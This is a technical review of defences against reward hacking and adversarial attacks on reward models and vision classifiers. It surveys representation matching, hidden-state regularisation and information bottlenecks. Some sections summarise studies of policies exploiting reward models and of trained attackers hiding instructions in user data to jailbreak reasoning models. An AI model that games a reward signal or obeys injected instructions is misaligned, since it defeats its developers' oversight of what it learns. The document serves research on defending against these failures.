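The tiny changes that fool classifiers don't fool people, so networks that represent pictures as people do might not be fooled either. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) measured how closely the representations of 491 vision models match people's, using more than 425,000 judgements that 1,200 people made about how similar two pictures were. They did not train the models to match people, so their results are correlational.

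Their theory treats comparisons such as "is picture A closer to B than to C?" as bits sent from a teacher to a student. If the two disagree on a share $q$ of comparisons, each answer carries

$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits of usable information. At 10 percent disagreement this is 0.53 bits, so the student needs about 1.9 answers for each useful bit. At 40 percent it needs about 34. At 90 percent it again needs only 1.9, because a student that knows the answers are mostly reversed can flip them. The theory therefore predicts a U-shape, in which models with very high or very low similarity to people learn new classes from a few examples better than models in between.

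The data supported this for learning from few examples and for recognising objects in sketches and other unfamiliar styles. The most human-like models also did best on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that most ImageNet classifiers get wrong. By one measure of similarity, the five most human-like models averaged 59.9 percent accuracy on it, the five in the middle 10.3 percent and the five least human-like 30.9 percent. After a correction for general accuracy, more human-like models still had an advantage, but the correlations were only modest.

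Sucholutsky and Griffiths call ImageNet-A a test of natural adversarial examples. Its images are difficult, but nobody optimised them against the model being tested, so good results on ImageNet-A are weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who searches for inputs that fool it.

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) ran AutoAttack on 118 vision models and compared the models' adversarial accuracy with their scores on 106 benchmarks. The benchmarks measured similarity to primate brain activity, similarity to human behaviour, and performance on engineering tasks such as recognising distorted pictures. Average similarity to brain activity explained at most 13 percent of the variation in adversarial accuracy. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7 percent under the weakest attack and had no statistically significant relation to robustness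 under stronger ones. Many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness.

Some narrower benchmarks predicted robustness much better. They measured responses to textures in early visual areas of the brain, or whether a model identifies an object by its shape when shape and texture conflict. This result fits the theory of non-robust features, since small pixel changes alter fine texture more easily than overall shape. It doesn't show that training a model to prefer shapes would make it robust, because some training methods may produce both shape preference and robustness. The attacks were also very weak, because Hoak and colleagues limited them to changes of at most 1/255 per pixel to spread out the models' scores.

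Hoak and colleagues had to exclude seven models with a front end that imitates the primary visual cortex, because AutoAttack could not run on them. They attribute the failure to altered or masked gradients. They also suspect that earlier research, which had reported that this design improved robustness, overestimated that robustness.

### Classifier robustness in 2025 and 2026

None of these matching methods has displaced adversarial training. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, still describe it as the most effective defence in practice, but they note a persistent weakness in which adversarial accuracy on test images often peaks partway through training and then declines, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Evaluation has improved more clearly, and AutoAttack is now the usual minimum test.

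Lee and Chung also explain why a more robust teacher can make a student worse. They studied methods that match the teacher's outputs while an attack runs on the student. They trained 60 models of each of four network architectures, using six methods and ten random seeds, and looked for CIFAR-10 training pictures that all 60 misclassified under attack. The smallest architecture had 8,979 such pictures out of 50,000 and the largest had 1,559, so whether a picture can be learned robustly depends partly on the network.

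Their mathematical model has two classes and a student that cannot represent one of the robust features. With $z$ for the student's score in favour of the correct class and $s$ for the teacher's, the loss on an attacked picture is

$$\sigma(s)\log(1+e^{-z})+\sigma(-s)\log(1+e^{z})$$

where $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$. If the teacher is undecided, with $s = 0$, the loss is lowest at $z = 0$, so a student that can't see the feature has nothing to gain from a confident answer. If the teacher is confident, the loss keeps pushing $z$ upwards. The student can only comply by memorising random details of the training picture, and those details eventually overwhelm the robust features it did learn.

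In practice, the teacher should be uncertain about the pictures the student can't learn robustly. In Lee and Chung's experiments, this uncertainty was a strong indicator of the student's robustness. Their theory concerns outputs, but it would also help explain why VGG11 did so badly when it copied the hidden states of ResNet50.

### When matching worked

Matching protected classifiers against stronger attacks only when an adversarial search had shaped the target or the training images. Robust representation matching runs this search once, while training the teacher, and any number of students can reuse the result, whereas TRADES repeats the search for every network. Methods without this search, such as pairing random clean images or copying an ordinary teacher, failed once researchers adjusted the attack. Similarity to people, which also involves no search, was on average a weak predictor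 of robustness at best.

When the student was trained only on clean images, matching the teachers' hidden states transferred far more robustness than matching the same teachers' outputs. The student also had to be able to compute what the teacher computed, so it helps if the student is at least as complex. This limits how much matching can improve on the best robust network already available.

All of these successes were against small changes to images, but a policy writing text for a reward model is not limited to small changes. Even for images, protection could disappear when the attacker was allowed slightly larger changes, as it did for networks trained on robustified data.

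## What changes when representation matching is applied to a reward model

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a reward model to copy the hidden states of an adversarially trained teacher, or to give a response and its attacked version the same hidden state. The closest methods match outputs instead. *reWordBench* (2025) trains reward models to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. *RM-Distiller* (2026) trains a reward model to match how strongly a large language model prefers one response to another, and keeps the reward model's text predictions close to those of the large language model. The case for matching hidden states therefore rests on the mathematics of the reward head and on experiments with other kinds of network.

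### A translated procedure

The procedure below adapts robust representation matching, which Vaishnavi and colleagues designed for image classifiers. Nobody has tested it in this form.

The teacher is an adversarially trained reward model, such as one hardened with the methods of Bukharin and colleagues or Tamber and colleagues. The developer freezes it, runs it on a collection $M$ of prompts and responses, and stores its last hidden state for each. A state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits takes about 8 kilobytes, so the states for 100,000 responses fit in less than a gigabyte. The student starts as an ordinary language model with a new reward head, and minimises

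$$L=\mu\,L_{\mathrm{BT}}+\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(x,y)\in M}\big\|h_S(x,y)-h_T(x,y)\big\|^2$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss on labelled comparisons, and the second pulls the student's hidden state $h_S$ towards the teacher's $h_T$. The matching term doesn't train the reward head, but the student can copy the teacher's head if the two hidden states have the same size. Otherwise, one added linear layer can convert the student's state to the teacher's size.

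Matching hidden states instead of outputs makes at least as much sense for reward models as it did for image classifiers, because a reward model outputs a single number rather than a probability for every class. Two responses can both score 1.5 for unrelated reasons, so a student trained to match only the score can compute it from different features than the teacher does.

The last hidden state is the obvious layer to match because the reward head takes it as input. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) give some reason to match earlier layers too in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They asked a small chatbot questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and overwrote its activations with those from the same question without the suggestion. The chatbot resisted the suggestion 49 percent of the time with its activations unchanged, 65 percent when they overwrote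 one intermediate layer, and 86 percent when they overwrote all layers. Earlier layers can be matched only if the teacher and student share an architecture, and preferably a starting checkpoint.

Vaishnavi and colleagues used cosine distance, which never exceeds 2, but squared distance can be far larger. For example, two states of length 64 at right angles have a squared distance of 8,192, so a value of $\mu$ that worked with one distance won't work with the other. Irpan and colleagues multiplied their squared distance by 0.0001 because even small gradients on activations can change a model's behaviour a lot.

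A third option is to match how the states are arranged relative to one another, rather than their values. *BIRD* (Pogoncheff and Beyeler, 2025) trains a student so that inputs with similar states in the teacher also have similar states in the student. It measures this with centred kernel alignment, which works for states of different sizes. On a hundred-class image dataset, one student's accuracy over clean and corrupted images was 52.0 percent without a teacher, 52.2 percent when it matched the teacher's activations and 57.4 percent when it matched their arrangement. However, the corruptions were things like noise and blur, not adversarial attacks.

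The choice of texts probably matters most. The matching term needs no human labels because the teacher supplies the target. $M$ can therefore include the original comparisons, responses from policies at various stages of training, and any text that a reward model has previously scored wrongly. *OPRD* (2026) trains a student language model on a teacher's hidden states, using text the student has just generated. A reward model doesn't generate text, so the equivalent is to match on the latest responses from the policy being trained against it.

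The method can also do without a teacher. Irpan and colleagues' activation consistency training uses a frozen copy of the starting network as the reference. They applied it to prompts, but for a response $y$ and a harmless variant $\tilde y$ the loss would be

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|h_{\theta}(x,\tilde y)-h_{\theta_0}(x,y)\big\|^2$$

where $\theta_0$ are the frozen weights. Matching at every token position gave them unstable results, so they matched only the tokens with which both prompts end. That restriction suits a reward model, which usually computes its score at a closing token that every response shares.

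### What matching can guarantee

The derivation that follows is original analysis and not a published result, although it needs nothing beyond the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With a linear head, the gap between two scores satisfies

$$|r(x,A)-r(x,B)|=|w\cdot(h_A-h_B)|\le\|w\|\,\|h_A-h_B\|$$

Suppose the head has norm 2 and an attacker's edit moves the hidden state by at most 0.5. The score then changes by at most 1, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the edited response at most a 73 percent chance of beating the original. If a better response scored 3 points higher than the original, it still scores at least 2 points higher than the edited version.

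Under a KL penalty of strength 0.1, even a reward gap of 1 makes the best policy multiply the odds of the overrated response by about 22,000. The hidden states therefore have to be closer if the developer plans to optimise harder.

The bound for a teacher and its student is looser, because each of the two responses adds an error. If the student copies the teacher's head, and each of its hidden states lies within 0.5 of the teacher's, then the gap between two responses can differ from the teacher's gap by up to 2. The student is certain to agree with the teacher only on pairs where the teacher gives its favourite at least an 88 percent chance. If the student learns a head of its own, then

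$$r_S-r_T=w_S\cdot(h_S-h_T)+(w_S-w_T)\cdot h_T+\text{constant}$$

and matching does nothing about the middle term. For a hidden state of length 64, a difference of 0.1 between the heads could move the score by 6.4 points. Copying the head looks like the better choice wherever it's possible.

The bound describes the worst case, in which the hidden state moves exactly along $w$. In 4,096 dimensions, a random movement of length 0.5 has almost no component in that direction and would typically change the score by about 0.016. A matched student can therefore look very stable on random edits even though an attacker who searches along $w$ can still raise the score by the full point.

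*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that the more similar a policy's deep hidden states were for two responses, the smaller the difference between the scores a reward model gave them. This is a correlation on ordinary responses, and it involves the policy's hidden states rather than the reward model's.

The network can also reduce the loss without gaining the guarantee. If both states in a pair come from the network in training, it can divide all its hidden states by ten and multiply its head weights by ten. Every score stays the same, but the squared distance falls by a factor of 100. Using a frozen reference mostly prevents this. In either case, the number to report is the product of head norm and distance, because distance alone does not limit how much the scores can differ.

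Cosine matching does not bound the difference in reward if the lengths of hidden states can vary. For example, two states with lengths 10 and 20 can point in the same direction, at 60 degrees to a reward head of norm 2. Their cosine distance is zero, but they score 10 and 20, so the longer one wins with 99.995 percent probability under the Bradley-Terry formula. Centred kernel alignment has the same weakness because it ignores overall scale.

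Many language models limit the damage with a final normalisation layer. In Llama-style models, this layer rescales the state so that its length is $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, and then multiplies each dimension by a learned constant. Folding those constants into the head gives new head weights $w'$ and a state of fixed length. For a cosine distance $c$, the bound becomes

$$|r(x,A)-r(x,B)|\le\|w'\|\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{2c}$$

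With $d=4{,}096$ and a norm of 2, a cosine distance of 0.01 still allows a gap as large as 18. Keeping the gap below 1 requires a cosine distance below about 0.00003, which is an angle of less than half a degree. Normalisation gives a finite bound on the gap where there was none, but the bound is of little practical use unless the match is nearly perfect.

### Why the image result may not carry over

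These bounds apply only to texts on which the distance between the student's and teacher's representations has been measured. This mattered less for image classifiers, because a student that matched its teacher on ordinary images had a fair chance of matching it on slightly altered ones. But matching on fluent answers doesn't teach a student reward model to match its teacher on gibberish or a single empty sentence.

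*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) contains a bound that shows how quickly such assurances weaken with distance. Let $\Delta$ be the error in the head's weights and $\Sigma$ the covariance of hidden states over the starting policy's responses. If $\Delta^\top\Sigma\Delta\le B$, meaning that the head's error is small on ordinary responses, then for any hidden state $h$

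$$|\Delta\cdot h|\le\sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h}$$

The second factor measures how unusual the state is, so a state that scores ten times as high on it gets a bound ten times as loose. This is the optimistic case, where only the head is wrong. A matched student can also place an unfamiliar response in the wrong part of the space, perhaps among the good answers, and then no distance measure would flag it.

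The developer can put strange text into $M$, but copying the teacher's hidden states for that text is useful only if the teacher handles it well. The developer cannot assume that a hardened reward model will. Editing attacks still often succeed against Tamber and colleagues' models, and Bukharin and colleagues tested theirs only against the attack method that had produced its training data.

A student may also inherit its teacher's vulnerabilities. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* found, across 20 open-weight language models, that attacks transfer more often between models with similar representations. Transfer also increased after distillation on harmless text made models more similar. For reward models, this would mean that an attacker who can study a published teacher would find every student easier to attack.

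Choosing the teacher by its robustness alone isn't safe either. Lee and Chung distilled image networks into new networks of the same architecture. Using an early checkpoint as the teacher reduced the student's overfitting, while using the final, overfitted one made it worse. They propose a teacher that is uncertain on inputs where the student can't match it. Hidden-state matching has no obvious way to pass on that uncertainty, because the loss penalises any difference from the teacher's state, whether or not the teacher is confident. A developer could give less weight to responses on which the student persistently fails to match the teacher, though this would also reduce its training on the hardest cases.

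Perhaps the most basic difficulty is that a reward model is supposed to notice small changes. A classifier should ignore any change within the attack limit. A reward model should react sharply to a missing "not" or a false step in a proof. The score bound, read backwards, puts a number on this:

$$\|h_A-h_B\|\ge\frac{|r(x,A)-r(x,B)|}{\|w\|}$$

If people prefer $A$ nine times out of ten, the scores must differ by about 2.2, so with a head of norm 2 the hidden states must be at least 1.1 apart. If representation matching pulls them closer than that, the reward model can no longer represent the strength of that preference correctly.

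This problem mostly affects the version without a teacher, which needs pairs of responses that deserve the same score. Adversarial outputs rarely come in such pairs. A gibberish answer has no clean original, and padding a good answer with an irrelevant sentence should lower its score slightly. Tamber and colleagues' penalty allows for this because it acts only when the damaged copy scores higher, whereas a distance penalises movement in both directions. Irpan and colleagues had a similar worry that chatbots might learn to ignore too much, but they saw little sign of it, though they did not test exhaustively.

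*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of both the benefit and the drawback of representation matching on actual reward models. Its method sorts responses into groups by a property that shouldn't matter, such as length, and penalises the maximum mean discrepancy between groups, a measure of how much their distributions differ. It doesn't need paired responses because it only matches the groups' distributions. The paper motivates the penalty in terms of the hidden representation but defines the final loss on scores, so its results don't clearly show the effect of matching hidden states.

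In one test, the chosen response opened with "Yes, you are right." in 80 percent of comparisons. A policy trained against an ordinary reward model then used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers on 92.7 percent of test prompts. The penalty reduced this to 62.6 percent, and to 19.8 percent when Wang and colleagues applied it separately within the chosen and the rejected responses.

The separate penalty did much worse on film reviews. The policy had to label reviews as positive or negative after training on data in which every positive review mentioned one particular topic, such as music. On reviews that mentioned the topic, average accuracy was 73.9 percent with an ordinary reward model, 88.0 percent with the pooled penalty and 57.6 percent with the separate one. On restaurant reviews, the separate penalty raised accuracy above 97 percent, and the method gave no way to predict in advance which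 dataset would suffer.

### Evidence from language models that write text

Several experiments have matched hidden states in chatbots, where the attacker writes a prompt and succeeds if the model misbehaves. The natural alternative is output matching, which trains the model to answer an attacked prompt as it would answer the clean version.

Irpan and colleagues found output matching much stronger than activation matching against jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get it past the model's refusals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash still answered 38.1 percent of jailbreaks after activation matching, compared with 5.7 percent after output matching. But it also answered more of the harmless requests that looked suspicious after activation matching, 88.3 percent compared with 75.5 percent. Using both together was no better than output matching alone.

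The two methods also changed the network differently. Output matching moved the hidden states for clean and attacked prompts further apart, even as the answers became more similar. Equal outputs evidently don't require similar hidden states, and this should also be true of reward models trained to give paraphrases equal scores.

The comparison between output matching and activation matching looks different when the attacker adapts. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tested five models that reason at length before they answer. They used reinforcement learning to train a fresh attacker against each defended model, much as a policy is trained against a reward model. The attacker hid an instruction in the user's data and succeeded if the model's answer began with the word the attacker had specified.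 Without a defence, it succeeded nearly every time. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, it succeeded 57.4 percent of the time against output matching and 37.0 percent against activation matching, although output matching had done better on that model against fixed attacks.

Activation matching worked better than the other defence on four of the five models, but on one of those four neither was really effective. It reduced the adaptive attacker's jailbreak success rate to near zero on three models. General knowledge scores dropped by a few points.

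The conflicting results for reward models trained to score paraphrases alike may be a parallel case. *reWordBench* reports that this training also helps against other fixed alterations of the text, whereas Tamber and colleagues found that it helped very little against their searches. Matching the hidden states of paraphrases might hold up better under search if reward models behave like Shah and colleagues' chatbots. This is a guess, but it would take little work to test.

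In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) matched hidden states to human concepts instead of to another network. They started from prototype theory, which holds that people organise a concept around central examples and judge other cases by how typical they are. Across 23 language models, the hidden states often failed to separate opposed moral categories or to reflect how typical a case was within its category. Neither larger models nor further alignment training fixed this.

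Representational similarity optimisation trains a model's hidden states to reproduce the structure of human moral judgements, without supervising written answers. Its developers compared it with standard training on answers, using the same 251,334 human annotations for both. Training on answers taught the models the intended judgements but left their internal categories largely unchanged and made them more vulnerable to attack. Training on representations improved explicit judgements less but made the models more robust across sizes, benchmarks and types of attack. In related work, Li and Teng adjusted individual moral features inside the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the adjusted model won 75 percent of pairwise comparisons on Flames, an adversarial benchmark.

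The matched comparison is unusually relevant because a reward model also learns from verdicts alone. The Bradley–Terry loss rewards the right order of scores, however the network arrives at it. But the study concerns models that generate text, and it measures robustness as the ability to recognise disguised harmful requests. It doesn't involve a reward head or optimising responses against a score. A reward model could represent moral categories just as people do and still give high scores to responses that repeat the prompt or lack punctuation, since those flaws have nothing to do with morality. The result seems most likely to transfer to the safety part of a reward model's job.

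### Why it may still be worth trying

Representation matching takes little compute if a robust teacher exists. Based on Bukharin and colleagues' figures, training a reward model with two rounds of hardening takes about 480 GPU hours, compared with 32 for ordinary training. Five hardened reward models would take 2,400 hours. One hardened teacher and five matched students would take about 640, plus the time to run the teacher once over $M$. The saving nearly disappears with Tamber and colleagues' method, which needs only about 36 GPU hours per model.

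A developer who already has a robust teacher could simply use it as the reward model. Matching makes sense when the reward model has to change, for instance because a better base model has come out or the product needs new comparisons. Evidence from image models is mixed on how well matching works in this case. Large students gained little from a weak teacher in Vaishnavi and colleagues' experiments, but Pogoncheff and Beyeler's method improved a student 25 times the size of its teacher, closing 22 percent of the gap to a network trained directly on corrupted pictures. A later version of *BIRD* reports that its method also improved the safety of language models when combined with direct preference optimisation, a direct alignment method.

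The teacher can also serve as the second reward model in Adv-RM's attack, a use that image classifiers didn't need. The attack then finds responses on which the student has failed to copy the teacher, and the developer can add them to $M$ without having anyone label them. Repeating this would address the flaws that only the student has, but it can't reveal those it shares with the teacher. The more closely the two match, the larger the proportion of remaining flaws that will be shared.

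## Constraining the hidden states while the reward model is trained

Representation matching needs either a robust teacher or pairs of responses that deserve the same score. Four other methods need neither. They train the reward model on its ordinary comparisons and add loss terms that constrain its hidden states.

All four methods address the same weakness, which is that a network can lower the Bradley–Terry loss by using any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses in the training data, whether or not people care about it. One method preserves what the language model learned before reward training, and another limits extreme scores. The other two pass the hidden state through a narrow layer that should keep only the information needed to compute the score.

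### Keeping the ability to write text

The reward head usually replaces the language model's output layer (the language-model head) and starts with random weights. The first updates pass through this untrained head and can distort features that the network learned in pretraining. Researchers had described this effect in image classifiers, and Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, looked for it in reward models.

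After training on 8,000 comparisons, a fully trained reward model scored 65.1 percent on HHH-Alignment, a benchmark of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that differs from the training data. A model with a frozen body, in which only the head could learn, scored 68.8 percent. The two were level on MT-Bench, a second unfamiliar benchmark. Freezing stops helping when data is plentiful. With 400,000 comparisons, the fully trained model scored 73.4 percent on HHH-Alignment and the frozen one scored 66.4 percent.

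Their method, the generalizable reward model (GRM), lets the whole network learn but keeps the language-model head alongside the reward head. Both heads read the same last-layer hidden states, and training minimises

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{BT}}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_c\mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $\pi(y_c\mid x)$ is the probability that the language-model head gives to the chosen response, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The default settings are $\alpha=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$. Suppose a chosen response has a log probability of $-200$, or one nat per token over 200 tokens. The text term is then 20 before weighting and 0.2 after it. A reward model that guesses has a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.69, so the text term matters without dominating.

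This constraint is looser than matching a frozen copy of the network. The language-model head is also trained, so the hidden states can change as long as the head can still predict the next word from them.

Yang, Ding and colleagues derive the text term from an adversarial problem. They begin with a reward model that minimises its usual loss plus a multiple of the best result any policy could achieve against it, counting the policy's reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The best policy is $\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_0(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Its result on a prompt is $\beta\log Z(x)$, and rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ gives, for any response $y$,

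$$\beta\log Z(x)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

If chosen responses have an average score of zero, averaging this equation over them removes $r$. Keeping the adversary's result low then amounts to raising the probability that $\pi^*$ gives to chosen responses, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (training a language model to imitate examples).

The last step removes the connection to the adversary. In the derivation, $\pi^*$ is determined by the reward model's own scores, so changing its probabilities means changing the scores. But computing $Z(x)$ takes too much computation because it sums over every possible response, so GRM replaces $\pi^*$ with the separate language-model head, which shares the reward model's hidden states but not its scores. GRM doesn't search for overrated responses during training, and the derivation doesn't guarantee that the reward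 model would resist one.

The experiments nevertheless show a clear gain on unfamiliar data. The table gives accuracy for reward models built on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The ensemble averages the scores of three reward models.

| Comparisons | Method | Held-out training data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Ordinary training | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
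| 400,000 | Ensemble | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Ordinary training | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Ensemble | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

GRM lost little accuracy when the training data shrank tenfold. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, cutting the data from 400,000 comparisons to 40,000 lowered the RewardBench average from 79.5 to 78.3 percent with GRM and from 76.3 to 68.2 percent without it. Two variants of GRM replaced imitation with direct preference optimisation, which trains the language-model head on both responses in a pair. They did about as well as the imitation version with 400,000 comparisons but worse with 40,000.

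To measure overoptimisation, Yang, Ding and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter gold model label 20,000 comparisons and trained new reward models on them. In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 405 responses, a KL divergence of about 5 nats, the 7-billion-parameter GRM reached a gold score of 1.5 and the ordinary reward model reached 0.5. They also trained policies with the standard reinforcement learning algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO), using no KL penalty. The gold scores of policies trained with the baseline reward models began to fall early, while those of policies trained with GRM rose along with GRM's own scores. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, the gold score with GRM still peaked above 1.0 and showed no marked decline.

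The gold model was itself a Mistral model, trained on the full dataset that the 20,000 prompts came from, so it may share errors with the reward models being tested. The comparison between methods is still fair, but the lack of a decline under GRM is weaker evidence than it would be with human judges.

### Limiting extreme scores and hidden-state lengths

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace the problem to the length of the last hidden state, the one that the reward head reads. With a linear head and no constant term, the score is

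$$r(x,y)=\|w\|\,\|h(x,y)\|\cos\psi$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the head's weights $w$ and the hidden state $h$. In their experiments, $\|w\|$ began near 1 and stayed within about 2 percent of it. The gradient explains why. With $\Delta r$ for the gap between the chosen and rejected scores, the gradient for the head has size

$$\sigma(-\Delta r)\,\|h_c-h_r\|$$

The head changes little during training because the second factor is small early on, when the hidden states $h_c$ and $h_r$ lie close together, and the first factor is small later, when the gap in scores is wide. Training therefore widens the gap mostly by moving the hidden states. Hong and colleagues found that the distances between chosen and rejected states grew throughout training and became more uneven, with a tail of very large values.

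They conclude that excessive variation in the lengths of hidden states is the main source of overoptimisation. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they use "overoptimisation" to mean that a reward model's accuracy rises on familiar data but stalls or falls on unfamiliar data. In an ordinary reward model, the hidden states had a different range of lengths on unfamiliar text than on training text, while in their regularised model both ranges were narrow and similar. A loss that separately pushes up the scores of chosen responses and pushes down those of rejected ones, which should spread the states further, did worse than the Bradley–Terry loss in every test.

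However, the uneven lengths probably don't cause overfitting directly and look more like a symptom of it. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Hong and colleagues plot lengths between 90.75 and 92.75, a range of about 2 percent. At a fixed angle to the reward head, varying the length across that range changes a score of 3 by less than 0.07, so differences in direction must account for nearly all of the difference between scores. The final normalisation layer in such models almost fixes the length of the last hidden state, which would explain the narrow range.

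Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds one term to the loss for each batch $B$ of comparisons:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{BT}}+\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i=1}^{|B|}\big[r(x_i,y_{i,c})+r(x_i,y_{i,r})\big]\right)^2$$

As written, this formula penalises the square of the batch's average score, but the gradient printed in the same paper pulls each score towards zero in proportion to its size. If a batch contains one score of 10 and one of $-10$, the formula gives no penalty because the average is zero, while the printed gradient pulls both scores towards zero, as a penalty on the average squared score would. The paper explains its results by saying that the penalty restrains extremes in both directions, which only a penalty on squared scores does directly. A developer who wants to reproduce the results should check which version the released code uses.

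The main experiment used 51,200 comparisons of responses from 17 language models, with a reward model called ArmoRM as the gold reward. Hong and colleagues then tested on new prompts, on responses from four other language models, and on both together. They measured agreement with the gold ranking by Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. When both the prompts and the response models were new, the penalty raised $\tau$ from 0.587 to 0.611 for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 0.609 to 0.631 for a Llama model of the same size. It made almost no difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Without the penalty, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.705 when only the prompts were new, so changing the response models lowered $\tau$ by 0.118, and the penalty recovered only about a fifth of that drop.

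The penalty also helped in reinforcement learning. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained against the ordinary reward model stopped gaining gold reward in the second half of training, while one trained against the regularised model continued to improve. Gold reward did not collapse in either run, so this experiment does not show that the penalty prevents collapse.

At 8 billion parameters there was no gold reward, so Hong and colleagues turned to RM-Bench, a benchmark that groups pairs by difficulty.

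| $\lambda$ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs and lowered it on easy ones, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. Hong and colleagues defend this trade-off by citing the benchmark's finding that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts the quality of the trained policy, while accuracy on easy pairs barely predicts it. The model with $\lambda=0$ was a published checkpoint from Skywork, so other differences in training may also have contributed to the changes in accuracy.

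A policy trained against the version with $\lambda=0.001$ wrote responses 39 percent shorter than one trained against the Skywork model. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for length, was 9.02 percent, compared with 8.41 percent for the other policy. The abstract reports this difference of 0.6 percentage points as a 7 percent increase. The drop in length is the more convincing result, since reward hacking typically produces long answers.

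Effective rank, which estimates how many directions a set of hidden states occupies, also supports the view that direction matters more than length. For the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model it was 23.3 on training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench, compared with 33.5 and 33.6 for the regularised model. So ordinary training had represented familiar responses in fewer directions than unfamiliar ones, and the penalty removed that difference.

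### Compressing the hidden state

InfoRM limits how much information reaches the score, to filter out features of a response that are irrelevant to human preference but that an ordinary reward model can overfit. Its developers introduced it at a conference in 2024 and extended it in October 2025 in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*.

The method applies the information bottleneck, a principle for learning representations that are both compact and useful. Let $X$ be the text, $Z$ a compressed representation and $Y$ the human preference. Mutual information $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another, and the aim is to maximise

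$$I(Z;Y)-\beta\,I(X;Z\mid Y)$$

The first term rewards information about the preference, and the second penalises whatever else $Z$ retains about the text. Neither can be computed directly for long texts, so InfoRM trains on a computable bound.

An extra layer on the language model, the encoder, turns each response into a mean $m_k$ and a standard deviation $s_k$ for every coordinate $k$ of $Z$. Training draws a random value $z_k=m_k+s_k\epsilon_k$, where $\epsilon_k$ is standard normal noise, and a small network $g$ converts the result into a score. The loss for one comparison is

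$$-\log\sigma\big(g(z_c)-g(z_r)\big)+\beta\sum_{y\in\{c,r\}}\sum_k\tfrac12\big(m_k^2+s_k^2-1-\log s_k^2\big)$$

The second part is the KL divergence between each coordinate's distribution and a standard normal one. A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every response has a divergence of zero and carries no information, because it is pure noise. A coordinate with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 has a divergence of 0.82 nats. At $\beta=0.1$ this adds 0.08 to the loss for that response, so training keeps the coordinate informative only if that reduces the loss on predicted preferences by more than 0.08.

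This filter selects information by its relevance to the labels, which can differ from its relevance to quality. If annotators preferred longer answers in the training data, length predicts $Y$, so the bottleneck's training objective favours keeping it.

InfoRM's most distinctive finding is that, in the compressed space, reward-hacking responses from trained policies lie far from the starting policy's responses, while normal ones lie among them. GPT-4 labelled the responses as hacking or normal, based on common patterns such as redundancy and excessive caution. The separation appeared with four language models on fifteen datasets, but not in an ordinary reward model's hidden states. InfoRM's explanation is that the compressed space keeps only structure related to preference, and hacked responses depart from that structure.

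A more mechanical explanation is also possible. The KL term keeps ordinary responses in a compact region around the origin, and the score depends on where a response lies within it. A policy that drives the score well above its usual range generally has to produce responses outside that region. Exploits that keep the score within its normal range, or that GPT-4 fails to recognise, would not show up as labelled outliers.

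To measure how far a response has strayed, InfoRM uses the Mahalanobis distance

$$D(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the starting policy's responses in the compressed space. It counts movement in units of ordinary variation. If responses usually vary by 1 along one coordinate and by 0.1 along another, independent one, a shift of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 along the first and 5 along the second.

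During reinforcement learning, the policy maximises $r(x,y)-\gamma D(z)$. A KL penalty discourages every unusual choice of words, whereas this penalty stays the same if a rewording leaves $z$ unchanged. It also fits the same paper's bound on errors in the reward head, which loosens as responses become more unusual, because it lowers scores most where the reward model has the least basis for them.

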